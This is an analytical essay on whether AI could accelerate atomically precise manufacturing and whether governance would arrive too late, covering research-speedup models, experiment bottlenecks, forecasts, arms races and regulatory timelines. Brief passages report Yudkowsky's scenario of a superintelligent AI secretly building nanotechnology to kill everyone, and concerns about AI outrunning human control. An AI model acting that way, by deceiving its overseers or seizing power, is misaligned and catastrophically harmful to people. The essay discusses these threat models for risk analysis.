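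In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) expect AI to help interpret data, run nanoscale simulations, analyse materials and design APM systems, but they do not estimate how much time this would save. They regard scaling up as a huge barrier, since large structures have many more points at which something can fail than tiny ones.

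### A century of progress in a decade

Another argument for premise 2 does not depend on the details of APM. More researchers produce more research, so if AI systems can do what researchers do, and their numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce, technological progress should speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a large and sustained speedup a technology explosion. They calculate how much extra research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years.

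Their formula is a standard one from the economics of growth:

rate of progress = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only 68%. The negative exponent on A represents "fishing out": people find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort. With these exponents, each time the level of technology doubles, keeping the same rate of progress takes about nine times as much research effort.

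The required effort follows in a few steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which in the formula sustains progress of about 1.25% a year. A century at that rate raises the level of technology about 3.5-fold.
2. Doing this in a decade means progressing ten times as fast. Because of stepping on toes, that takes a 21.5-fold jump in research effort.
3. Because of fishing out, effort must then keep growing by 40% a year to hold the new rate, which adds up to a further 29-fold over ten years.
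4. Multiplying the two gives about 620.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with a projection they call conservative. It starts when AI systems collectively do as much research thinking as all human researchers, which they think likely within two decades. They suppose that power shortages then stop the largest training runs from growing, and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Better algorithms still let a given chip do 2.5 times as much work each year, and the computing power available for running AI doubles annually. Together that is a fivefold increase a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the formula, this is enough for more than 300 years of progress. (A later passage in the paper gives a lower bound of ten-billion-fold, which does not match its own table.)

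Research also needs experiments, so the paper extends the formula to combine thinking with physical resources such as equipment and technicians' time. Thinking has a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. If physical resources do not grow, thinking has to grow more to compensate, and the same four steps give about 7,400 instead of 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 10,000, which is still a thousandth of their conservative projection.

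This apparently enormous margin depends heavily on the formula's assumption that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. The formula implies that ten million times as much thinking would raise effective research effort about 80,000-fold with no extra equipment. The weights also describe research in general, and thinking should have a smaller weight in a field that depends more on experiments. If that weight falls to about 0.36, the required increase in thinking reaches ten-million-fold, and the conservative projection is no longer enough.

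MacAskill and Moorhouse concede something similar in a footnote. If a growing population of AI researchers first takes on the tasks it can do side by side, the remaining work consists more and more of waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. They model this by making progress rise with the logarithm of effort, so ten million times the effort gives only about 13 times the rate of progress, even with no fishing out. They write that the case "no longer seems clear" once fishing out is added back.

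Their main reply is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, software and simulation-heavy fields could advance quickly while others lag. This is a fair point about the whole economy, but it doesn't show that APM would advance quickly, because APM may be one of the fields that lag. They expect slower gains wherever experiments are slow or expensive. A technology explosion could therefore happen without bringing APM soon.

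### Does AI research feed on itself?

The conservative projection assumes that AI does not speed up its own development. If it does, AI systems could surpass human researchers sooner and by much more. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought there was a roughly even chance that a software feedback loop would produce accelerating progress.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this loop by asking whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score by about seven points. The loop sustains itself only if those seven points make AI research productive enough to triple efficiency again,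 a gain of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. At that rate, seven points would nearly double research productivity, but the loop needs it to triple, so each round is weaker than the last. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way, but that the gain has been rising and could soon cross the threshold. They rightly call the calculation very rough, since it relies on reported productivity gains and AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending.

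Even if the loop became self-sustaining, it might not help much with APM. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, including much of coding and mathematics. Some APM tasks are like this, such as checking whether a simulated gear turns smoothly, but a computer cannot easily check whether a real tool leaves its carbon behind on a real surface.

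They also expect progress to come in spurts. If a process has two necessary parts and AI speeds up only one, the other soon takes up nearly all the remaining time and the gains stall. They apply this to the components of an AI system, but it applies equally to a laboratory.

### Experiments that cannot be hurried

Suppose an APM programme would take human researchers 20 years, including 5 years of experiments that cannot be sped up. If AI made the other 15 years of work 100 times faster, that work would take about eight weeks and the whole programme 5.15 years. Making the work a million times faster instead would save less than eight more weeks. The programme could never be more than four times faster, because the experiments would still take 5 years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering that the part of a task that cannot be accelerated limits the overall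 speed-up.

The table shows how the total changes if the experiments can also be shortened.

| Speed-up of everything except experiments | Experiments take 5 years | Experiments take 2 years | Experiments take 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 17 years | 16 years |
| 10-fold | 6.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 100-fold | 5.15 years | 2.15 years | 1.15 years |

Cutting the experiments from 5 years to 1 saves only a fifth of the total time at today's speed of thinking, but almost four-fifths if thinking is 100 times faster. So the more capable AI becomes, the more the pace of APM depends on how fast laboratories can run experiments.

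Automated laboratories could shorten the five years in two ways, the first of which is by working longer hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot working nearly around the clock puts in about five times the hours of an employee on a 40-hour week. If staff time accounts for most of the five years, they might shrink to about one. The gain would be small if most of the time is spent waiting for a chamber to pump down or a sample to cool, which already happens overnight.

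Laboratories can also run experiments side by side, which helps much more with some problems than with others. At ten minutes per attempt, including the image afterwards, one microscope would need 57 years to make the three million faultless attempts needed to show a failure rate below one in a million, while a thousand microscopes would need three weeks. But Drexler's successive generations of devices have to come one after another, because nobody can test a machine until the previous generation has made its parts. A thousand laboratories would not shorten that sequence, although AI could have the next design ready as soon as the parts were made.

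This means AI should speed up the soft path more. Chemists make folded DNA structures in a test tube, and a single small synthesis yields about a trillion copies, according to Shvydun and colleagues. An AI system could order hundreds of variants at once and learn from all of them, whereas CBN's method produces one structure at a time under one probe. But the soft path is also further from the stiff, dry machines that a nanofactory needs.

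MacAskill and Moorhouse make a good case that the amount of experimental work needed is not fixed. If experiments are scarce and AI reasoning is abundant, it becomes worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on choosing the most informative experiments and analysing their results. Better planning by AI might cut a programme's experiments from 5 years to 2. The programme might also take longer than expected, because large projects often run into unforeseen problems.

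Nobody knows what share of an APM programme would be experiments, so the 5 years in 20 is only an illustration. The same proportion can be applied to the 2023 guess that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing rate of research. If a quarter of that time were experiments that could not be sped up, even unlimited AI would leave at least 15 years. That would still be a large reduction, but getting down to "years or less" would also require much faster laboratories.

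### What simulation can replace

Computer simulations could replace some experiments. The number depends on what is being simulated, because moving parts are far easier to model than chemical reactions.

Drexler says in a note to his essay that existing software can easily model the machinery APM needs. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company has made a similar point in an online discussion. Engineers can make parts stiff enough, and run them slowly enough, that mechanical forces do not make or break bonds. Fast programs that treat atoms roughly as balls on springs can then model the parts well enough. He thinks AI could greatly raise engineers' productivity here, and a simulated bearing could replace many real prototypes.

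A mechanosynthesis step is different because it makes and breaks bonds. Predicting that requires quantum chemistry, which calculates how electrons rearrange. With the most accurate practical methods, computing time rises with about the seventh power of the system's size, so a system ten times larger takes ten million times as long. Faster methods scale with the third or fourth power, but their errors can be larger than the energy difference that decides which bond breaks. Chemists routinely use the accurate methods on small molecules, so the head of the company exaggerates when he says they can handle nothing bigger than helium. But a tool tip, a surface and everything close enough to affect the reaction make a much larger system than a small molecule.

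CBN's carbon experiments show that small errors in calculated bond energies can mislead researchers. Someone who trusted the calculations might have abandoned a reaction that usually works.

Quantum simulations are also limited in how much time they can cover. They advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so following a process that lasts a millisecond takes about a trillion steps.

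AI could get around some of this by learning shortcuts, as AlphaFold did for proteins. But AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and no such archive exists for mechanosynthesis. CBN has reported several hundred attempts at a handful of reactions, nearly all with close relatives of one molecule. The company's head concludes that AI could develop good approximations, but only with years of laboratory work to correct them, "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine".

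His opponent replied that a lack of human progress does not prove that a problem is intractable. Protein folding also looks hopeless in the worst case, but AI found regularities that worked for real proteins. Something similar might happen in chemistry, and there are early signs of it. A model trained on quantum simulations of crystals also worked well on liquids and gases, which were not in its training data.

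Both could be right. AI will probably find better approximations than humans have, but nobody could trust them for a new reaction without checking some cases in a laboratory. Each batch of experiments would probably improve the simulations, and the improved simulations would make the next batch smaller. AI would therefore speed up the early years least, because data are scarcest then.

### AI at the bench so far

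Laboratory evidence is limited. Much of the best evidence about AI's scientific ability comes from research on proteins, where data are plentiful, or from tasks done entirely on a computer.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic credited its Claude model with helping to discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Enzymes are the natural model for machines that hold molecules in place while they react, so real AI ability with enzymes would matter for the soft path. But a group in Copenhagen disputed the credit, saying it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*The New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). If so, AI may have shortened the last step of a project whose slow part was the laboratory work. Either way, understanding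 an existing enzyme system is easier than designing a molecular machine with no natural counterpart.

A randomised trial tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed a sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. So few people finished in either group that the difference is probably due to chance, but a large benefit to novices attempting the whole sequence would have been hard to miss. The result suggests that good instructions can't replace hands-on practice. It is weaker evidence about APM than it might seem, because a company would employ experts and robots, not novices. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

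Automating the instruments is more relevant. The Oak Ridge system that manipulates individual molecules takes over part of a skilled microscope operator's work, and CBN's routine of approaching, withdrawing and taking an image looks well suited to similar automation. Automating one instrument would speed up data collection but not sample preparation, and it would not supply the thousands of independently controlled probes that mass production requires.

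AI seems to have played little part in CBN's own results. The tool came from earlier paper designs, and the method came from turning a microscope upside down. Copilot's simulated referee comments came only after the experiments. The company may use AI in ways it has not described. As far as outsiders can tell, though, the most important recent progress towards APM came from people, so it is good evidence for the first premise and almost none for the second.

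### When APM might arrive

Few people have published forecasts of when APM might arrive, and fewer have separated out the effect of AI. The economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something like it was 100 to 300 years away.

In 2022 a researcher who had spent the equivalent of about nine months full-time on the subject made more detailed forecasts about "advanced nanotechnology", which is slightly broader than APM. He guessed that the field had come about 10% of the way in 35 years and that, if the technology is possible, the median date for its arrival is around 2110. He gave it a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

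For the case in which transformative AI comes first, he multiplied three guesses:

- a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible
- a 40% chance that it would then follow by 2040, if both of the above hold

The result is about 3%, which brings the total to 4–5%. He called the numbers "very made up", but they show how much the estimate depends on AI. Someone who now gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and keeps his other guesses, gets 10%. Complete certainty about AI would give 20%, with the remaining doubt being only about whether the technology is feasible and how fast it would follow.

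The 40% figure corresponds most closely to premise 2, and it should be higher if transformative AI arrives in 2030 than if it arrives in 2039. AI researchers have answered a broader version of the question cautiously. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent saw a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of AI reaching human level at all tasks, and an 80% chance within 30 years. These estimates had hardly changed since 2016. They concern technology in general, and APM could be slower than average for the reasons above.

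MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) include APM among the destructive technologies that a technology explosion could bring, but do not estimate when it might arrive.

The 2022 forecast is also out of date in another way. Its author expected development to be long and visible. Apart from a speed-up through AI, he thought he would mainly be wrong if the technical work proved much easier than it looked, most likely through surprisingly quick progress on the hard path. He named the project at Canadian Bank Note as one of the main efforts on that path, although he did not think its approach was the most promising. The results since the end of 2025 are the kind of surprise he had in mind, so his probabilities should probably go up, though not by much until someone demonstrates a reusable tool.

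Drexler's early forecasts are a reason for caution. In 1995 he was one of seven futurists who made predictions about the next 30 years, and a later evaluation ranked him last. He had expected complete molecular assemblers by 2026, along with the revival of people preserved by cryonics and the uploading of human minds into computers. His defenders point out that in 1986 he predicted a global hypertext system within a decade, which few others did, and that being wrong by a factor of two on APM would not be so bad. Whether he was wrong by only that much can't be tested until about 2055. He has mostly stopped attaching dates to technologies, and his recent essay does not say when APM will arrive.

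## Why governance might come too late

The third premise is that governance would lag behind APM. Nobody has had to govern APM yet, so the evidence comes from how long governments took to control other inventions and what happened in the meantime. Governments were usually slow. Whether a similar delay would matter for APM depends on how quickly the technology arrived and which of its harms a late law could still repair.

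### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Some of the delay comes from reluctant politicians, but much comes from the process of making rules. Legislatures keep to a calendar, dozens of governments have to ratify a treaty one by one, and officials need years to learn a subject well enough to regulate it. Institutions also learn largely from mistakes, and the law changes a few years after an inquiry reports on what went wrong.

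MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make this problem ten times worse. In the technology explosion they expect, research speeds up but people and institutions do not. To illustrate, they imagine the century since 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". In another version of the thought experiment, technology keeps its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

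Both versions assume that all technology speeds up together, which is unlikely. APM depends on slow experiments, so it may well advance more slowly than average. But regulators would also have to deal with the other technologies, and an agency handling new drugs, new weapons and new kinds of fraud in the same year would have little attention left for one company's APM experiments.

### Collingridge's dilemma

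Starting early does not fully solve the problem, because lawmakers who start early know very little about the technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

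Governance came late for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for example. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. By the time anyone suspected them of damaging the ozone layer, in 1974, CFCs were in refrigerators, foams and spray cans all over the world.

APM is still at an early stage, so a regulator who wanted to control it today would not know what to control. The hard path would rely on very cold microscopes in a few laboratories, which inspectors could count, while the soft path would rely on ordinary biochemistry equipment that thousands of laboratories own. Nobody knows whether the first nanofactory would need an industrial site's worth of power and cooling or would fit unnoticed in an office.

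The late stage could be worse for APM than for most technologies. CFCs took four decades to become entrenched, but a nanofactory that copied itself daily could become a thousand in ten days, and its designs would be files that anyone could send abroad. People might have only weeks in which they knew enough to write good rules and could still enforce them.

The dilemma is less severe for APM in one respect, because people already have a list of the dangers. They have written about cheap weapons and self-copying machines since Drexler's first book, whereas nobody in 1930 was worrying about CFCs and ozone. They still lack the technical details needed to write a workable rule.

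Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, apply the dilemma to APM and conclude that early information is especially valuable. But early information does not always settle which policy to choose. They cite a 2008 article by Marchant and colleagues, who pointed out that the precautionary principle supports opposite policies on APM. A cautious government might discourage research until it is sure that APM cannot cause a catastrophe, or encourage research because APM might prevent other catastrophes.

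Some ethicists, including Alfred Nordmann, argue that studying speculative technologies takes attention away from existing nanotechnology and makes unlikely futures seem more credible than they are. This is a reasonable worry about headlines and research budgets, but a weaker reason for nobody to study the question, since a few researchers cost very little and the possible harm is large. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong, which does not require a detailed forecast.

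### How long rules have taken

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Within a year it proposed international control of nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. By then five countries had tested a bomb.

Governments did better with ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989.

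The European Union's AI Act is the most recent and fastest case. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and it became law in August 2024. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind that could do research on APM, until August 2026, and some other parts of the law apply even later.

| Case | Clock starts | Rules take effect | Time taken | Technical change at ten times today's pace |
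|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | First test, July 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, March 1970 | 24.6 years | about 250 years |
| Ozone | Scientists' warning, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, January 1989 | 14.5 years | about 145 years |
| General-purpose AI in the EU | Proposed law, April 2021 | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 5.3 years | about 50 years |

At ten years of progress per calendar year, the EU's five years would span about fifty years of technical change. Fifty years before August 2026, the Apple I computer, a bare circuit board, had only just gone on sale. A comparable delay would mean that lawmakers began drafting rules for that machine and finished in time for today's AI systems. The two longer cases would outlast the fast decade, since MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a century of progress in ten years, not for that pace continuing for 25.

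The AI Act also shows how a technology can change while legislators are still writing the law. The 2021 draft had no rules specific to general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They took about a year, which is creditable, but if AI had been developing ten times faster, they might have had to make ten such additions in that time.

Governments can act faster than these times suggest. Nuclear control took so long mainly because the two strongest powers did not trust each other, and better procedures would not have changed that. Governments can also move quickly after a fright, and this seems to work best when somebody has already done the groundwork. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban crisis, but they had been discussing a ban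 since 1958. The ozone treaty came little more than two years after the discovery of the Antarctic hole, and built on a framework that governments had agreed in the same spring as the discovery.

But the table includes only cases in which governments succeeded. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 with no system of inspection. Negotiators later tried to add one but gave up in 2001 (Altmann, 2005, *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*), and the convention still has none. Umbrello and Baum suggested that APM could follow the example of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 and had produced no treaty more than a decade later.

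In the earlier illustration, AI cut a 20-year APM programme to 5.15 years. A law proposed on the programme's first day and moving at the EU's pace would take effect about seven weeks after the programme finished. If AI also cut the experiments from five years to two, the law would be three years late. Without AI, it would take effect almost 15 years before the programme finished. Nobody is likely to propose a law on the first day, because nothing would distinguish that day from any other.

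Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on premise 2. If APM takes decades, governments will probably have some rules in place, though perhaps bad ones. If it takes two or three years, new legislation would almost certainly come too late, and the world would have to rely on existing laws.

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons ban whole categories of weapon by their purpose, so they also cover weapons made in new ways. But Altmann noticed a gap. The chemical convention defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", and a tiny machine that damaged cells mechanically might not count. He proposed that the member states issue a clarifying statement at their next review conference. This would be a sensible and easy fix, but the conferences take place only about every five years.

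### Which harms cannot wait

Umbrello and Baum tried to work out whether APM would do more good than harm overall. They wrote its total value as a sum of seven terms, without putting numbers on any of them: general wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, artificial intelligence, space travel and everything else. The table gives their verdicts, and its last column adds a judgement of how much a late law could still achieve.

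| Area | Umbrello and Baum's verdict | What the outcome depends on | Could late rules still help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wealth | Probably a modest benefit | Who gets access, and what happens to people who lose their work | Largely, through taxes and public spending |
| Environment | Very large benefit, small harms | Whether people use cheap manufacturing to clean up or to extract more | Partly |
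| Military affairs | Possibly a net benefit, very uncertain | Arms control, and whether small violent groups get the technology | Hardly |
| Surveillance | Unclear | Legal limits on governments, and whether governments obey them | In a democracy, yes |
| Artificial intelligence | Harmful, possibly very | Whether much faster computers let AI outrun human control | Hardly |
| Space travel | Large but not urgent benefit | Little that is specific to governance | Mostly |

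They reason that two of the benefits, cleaner energy and a route to nuclear disarmament, are about as large as the two main harms, violence by rogue groups or states and a faster AI takeoff, so at first the two sides seem to cancel out. They then lean towards a net benefit because climate change is an established danger and the others are more speculative. They rightly admit that this judgment could easily be reversed.

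Two of the judgements are now dated. In 2018 Umbrello and Baum wrote that solar power could not compete with fossil fuels in most of the world, and they expected much of APM's climate benefit to come from making it cheap. Solar panels have since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity, so APM has less to add. Their assessment of the harm from AI assumed that APM would come first and supply faster computers to immature AI. If AI instead comes first and designs the nanofactory, some of that harm will already have happened or been avoided, although faster computers could still make a capable AI system much more capable.

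Adding up the terms also hides that some failures are easier to reverse than others. A country that distributes the new wealth badly for ten years can then change its tax laws, but the spread of a weapon, or a war that begins because one side feared falling behind, cannot be reversed in the same way. So governance could lag behind APM in most respects without disaster, provided it was on time in a few. The military case is the clearest of these and has the longest literature.

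### Arms races

The physicist Mark Gubrud wrote the most detailed early analysis, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for a Foresight Institute conference in 1997. He argued that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would be unstable in two senses drawn from Cold War strategy. An arms race is stable if building faster than a rival brings no lasting advantage, because the rival will match it. A crisis is stable if striking first brings no advantage. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, was fairly stable in both senses once each side could destroy the other after absorbing an attack.

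Self-copying factories would lead to an arms race because even a short delay would leave a country far behind. If factories double every day, a country that starts a week late has 1/128 of its rival's capacity. Gubrud assumed that they might copy themselves every fifteen minutes, in which case an hour's delay means a sixteenfold gap. Neither government could safely wait to see what the other was doing, and each would suspect the other of having already started.

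His argument about crises concerns places that nobody owns, such as the oceans and space. Opposing forces there would mix in enormous numbers at very short range. As crowding increased, a surprise attack would take less time, and the side that moved first would gain more.

The limits on growth described earlier (power, material and cooling) weaken the first argument somewhat. With daily copying, each country would hit them after two or three weeks, so the country that started a week late would catch up about a week after the leader stalled. Gubrud also expected the race to slow when supplies ran short. But a week of overwhelming superiority may be enough for a frightened government to do something terrible, or to believe that its rival is about to.

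Umbrello and Baum think the danger of an arms race may be overstated. Of about 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. They also say nothing comparable happened with chemical or biological weapons, but that claim is too strong, since the United States and the Soviet Union together stockpiled nearly 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The small number of nuclear states is better evidence, but so few countries have bombs partly because they are expensive and need rare materials. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would remove much of that obstacle.

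Others doubt that there will be anything to race for. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, which covers the whole field and not only APM, that the promised new class of weapons that would alter geopolitics "remains to be realized". This is still true, and it is a good reason not to spend heavily on defences against nanofactories, but it is weak evidence about whether an arms race would follow if someone built one.

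Gubrud expected no country to get more than a few years ahead. He thought a race would begin once APM seemed achievable with roughly five years' effort, and that several countries would then succeed at about the same time. His worst case, which closely resembles the second premise, was that APM would come after advanced AI, making the step from breakthrough to mass deployment probably "too swift to control". If APM came early, the world would have time to get used to the idea of self-copying factories.

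He saw no long-term way to avoid such a confrontation except a single security system for the whole world, which countries would build up by agreement. In the meantime he wanted them to complete nuclear disarmament. He also argued that limits on APM weapons should not be dismissed as impractical. If governments had the will, they could promise not to build huge arsenals, or the facilities for them, and let one another's monitors check. Such an agreement would be much easier to reach in peacetime than in the middle of a race, but arms control's only natural supporters are people who are afraid of war, and in peacetime there are few of those. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which political will is weak when limits are easiest to agree on.

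The response to Altmann's study shows how preventive arms control can fail. He set APM aside for reasons of space, though he thought governments should take it seriously because nothing obviously rules it out. For nearer technologies he proposed limits, including a general ban on mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, with exceptions for uses such as surgery. Inspectors could have checked compliance mostly by eye. Governments did not adopt the ban, and small armed drones are now common weapons of war.

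He also suggested that the leader in a technology could hold back on its own while others negotiated. In 2005 the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, so holding back would have put it at little disadvantage for some years. Whether this would work for APM depends on the size of the lead. A country that was three years ahead could wait for a treaty, but one that was three months ahead, and unsure even of that, probably would not.

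### What one survey found

The most quoted estimate of how likely all this is comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The medians were:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
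|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

These numbers are weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey informal. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes and had been listening to talks on how billions of people might die, according to Reason's *The End of Humanity*. Few of them can have been experts on APM, since few such experts exist. They also couldn't have known about the past decade of progress in AI, which is presumably why they thought nanotechnology was more likely than AI to kill a million people.

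The survey's 25% also looks high beside the more careful forecast from 2022. That forecast put the chance that the technology is feasible at 50% and, if so, its median arrival date at around 2110, which implies less than a 25% chance that it will exist by 2100. The survey's participants gave a 25% chance that it would have killed a million people by then. The 2022 forecast is itself mostly guesswork, but the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

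The survey shows that people who had thought about extreme risks in 2008 took APM weapons seriously, but its estimate of the probability is not reliable.

### Would people see it coming?

The third premise is that society would be unprepared. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, disputed this in an online exchange. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a superintelligent AI secretly develops nanotechnology and kills everyone before anyone can respond. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky imagines this happening to a world much like today's, whereas earlier waves of technology would have changed the world and its defences before AI could build such machines. He also argued that nanotechnology itself would arrive in visible, predictable steps and spread across society, and that people would build defences along the way.

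A defender of Yudkowsky's view answered that nobody has a theory of how much ability a given investment in AI will produce. Someone who doesn't know where the jumps will come should expect a smooth curve on average, but that expectation is no evidence that the real curve will be smooth. Within a few versions, language models gained the ability to talk usefully about most subjects.

On the technology itself, the evidence favours Barnett. Each generation of devices in atomically precise manufacturing has to follow the one before it, and AI might speed up those steps but could not skip them.

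But Barnett's argument depends on the steps being slow enough for people to respond, as well as gradual. Ten stages spread over twenty years would give governments a great deal of warning. The same ten stages in two years would be just as gradual, but each would last only about ten weeks.

Governance also depends on someone noticing a development and acting on it. Private companies don't have to publish their results, and outsiders know about CBN's only because the company chose to release them. Even public warnings can take years to lead to action. Molina and Rowland published theirs thirteen years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

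The defences are the least certain part. Umbrello and Baum point out that APM could make better sensors and countermeasures as well as better weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it currently costs much less to attack with a swarm of drones than to defend against one. Barnett's example of a defence was that people might by then have uploaded their minds into computers, where no virus could kill them, but that would require a technology at least as speculative as APM to arrive first. More ordinary defences, such as monitoring and protective equipment, are more plausible, but the defenders might need nanofactories of their own to produce them in time. In that case, Barnett's argument would depend heavily on the other assumption, that the technology would be spread across society and not held by one laboratory, which contradicts the fourth premise.

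### Leaving it to better AI

A more radical objection is that work on APM governance today is wasted. On this view, human institutions are slow, but that doesn't matter because AI would speed up governance too. If future AI systems are badly misaligned, rules for nanofactories won't save anyone, and if they are well aligned, they will write better rules than people can write now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems are better left until AI improves. There is little point in searching for drugs by hand now if AI will soon search far faster. But they argue that some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them, and some opportunities will disappear before then. For example, countries might agree today to share the benefits of advanced technology because none of them knows who will get it first. A guaranteed 20% of an enormous gain is worth more to a country than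 a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has the technology, it no longer has that reason to share.

New institutions also take years to negotiate, even with good advice. The AI Act gives a rough idea of how much AI advice could speed this up. Of the 63 months the Act took, about 32 went on drafting and bargaining, which AI might do much faster. Another 8 went on formal votes and publication, and 24 on a transition period for companies and regulators to prepare. Even if drafting and bargaining had taken no time, the law would still have taken more than two and a half years. Governments could choose a shorter transition, and in an emergency they surely would. But the bargaining may not shrink much, because it consisted partly of elected politicians finding out what they could accept.

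Officials also need to be able to use the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the strongest models available to the public. A regulator with no AI systems could then have to oversee a company with thousands of them working on APM. Governments can fix this in advance, which would be useful even if nobody ever builds a nanofactory.

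Their conclusion about nanotechnology is less urgent than their general argument. They expect nanotechnology to come late in the technology explosion and see "limited value in preparing now", though they would like a few people to develop expertise. Some people who worry specifically about APM disagree. An article on the news site Nanotechnology Now urged the United States to start work on international regulation as soon as possible, because the arrival date is uncertain and the regulation would be hard to set up. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, likewise treat APM's development time as a major unknown in judging its risks.

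MacAskill and Moorhouse are probably right about the order, given how much laboratory work remains. Even so, if APM arrives late in a fast decade, that could be only a few years from now, and being wrong about the order would have serious consequences. The order also depends partly on what AI companies choose to work on. A company could bring APM forward by putting its best systems to work on it, without needing any government's agreement.

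## One developer's decision and its responsibility

The fourth premise is that one developer would have the capability first, so its choices would affect everyone else. Building a nanofactory would take both an AI model and a chemistry laboratory. An AI company seems the obvious candidate, but it usually has no chemistry laboratory. CBN has one but, as far as outsiders can tell, no leading AI model of its own. The first owner might be an AI company that had bought a laboratory, a chemistry company that had rented a model, or a government that had taken control of either company.

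### How long a lead would last

The easiest lead to measure is the one over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Their makers cannot monitor how people use them or take them back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored each of these models on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary leader, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, includes several other estimates in *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings.

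| Published | What the comparison covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | about 4 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General ability | about 3 months | Raschka |

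The lag is longer for specialised skills. APM design would be specialised too, so six or seven months may be the better estimate, though nobody has measured the lag in that field.

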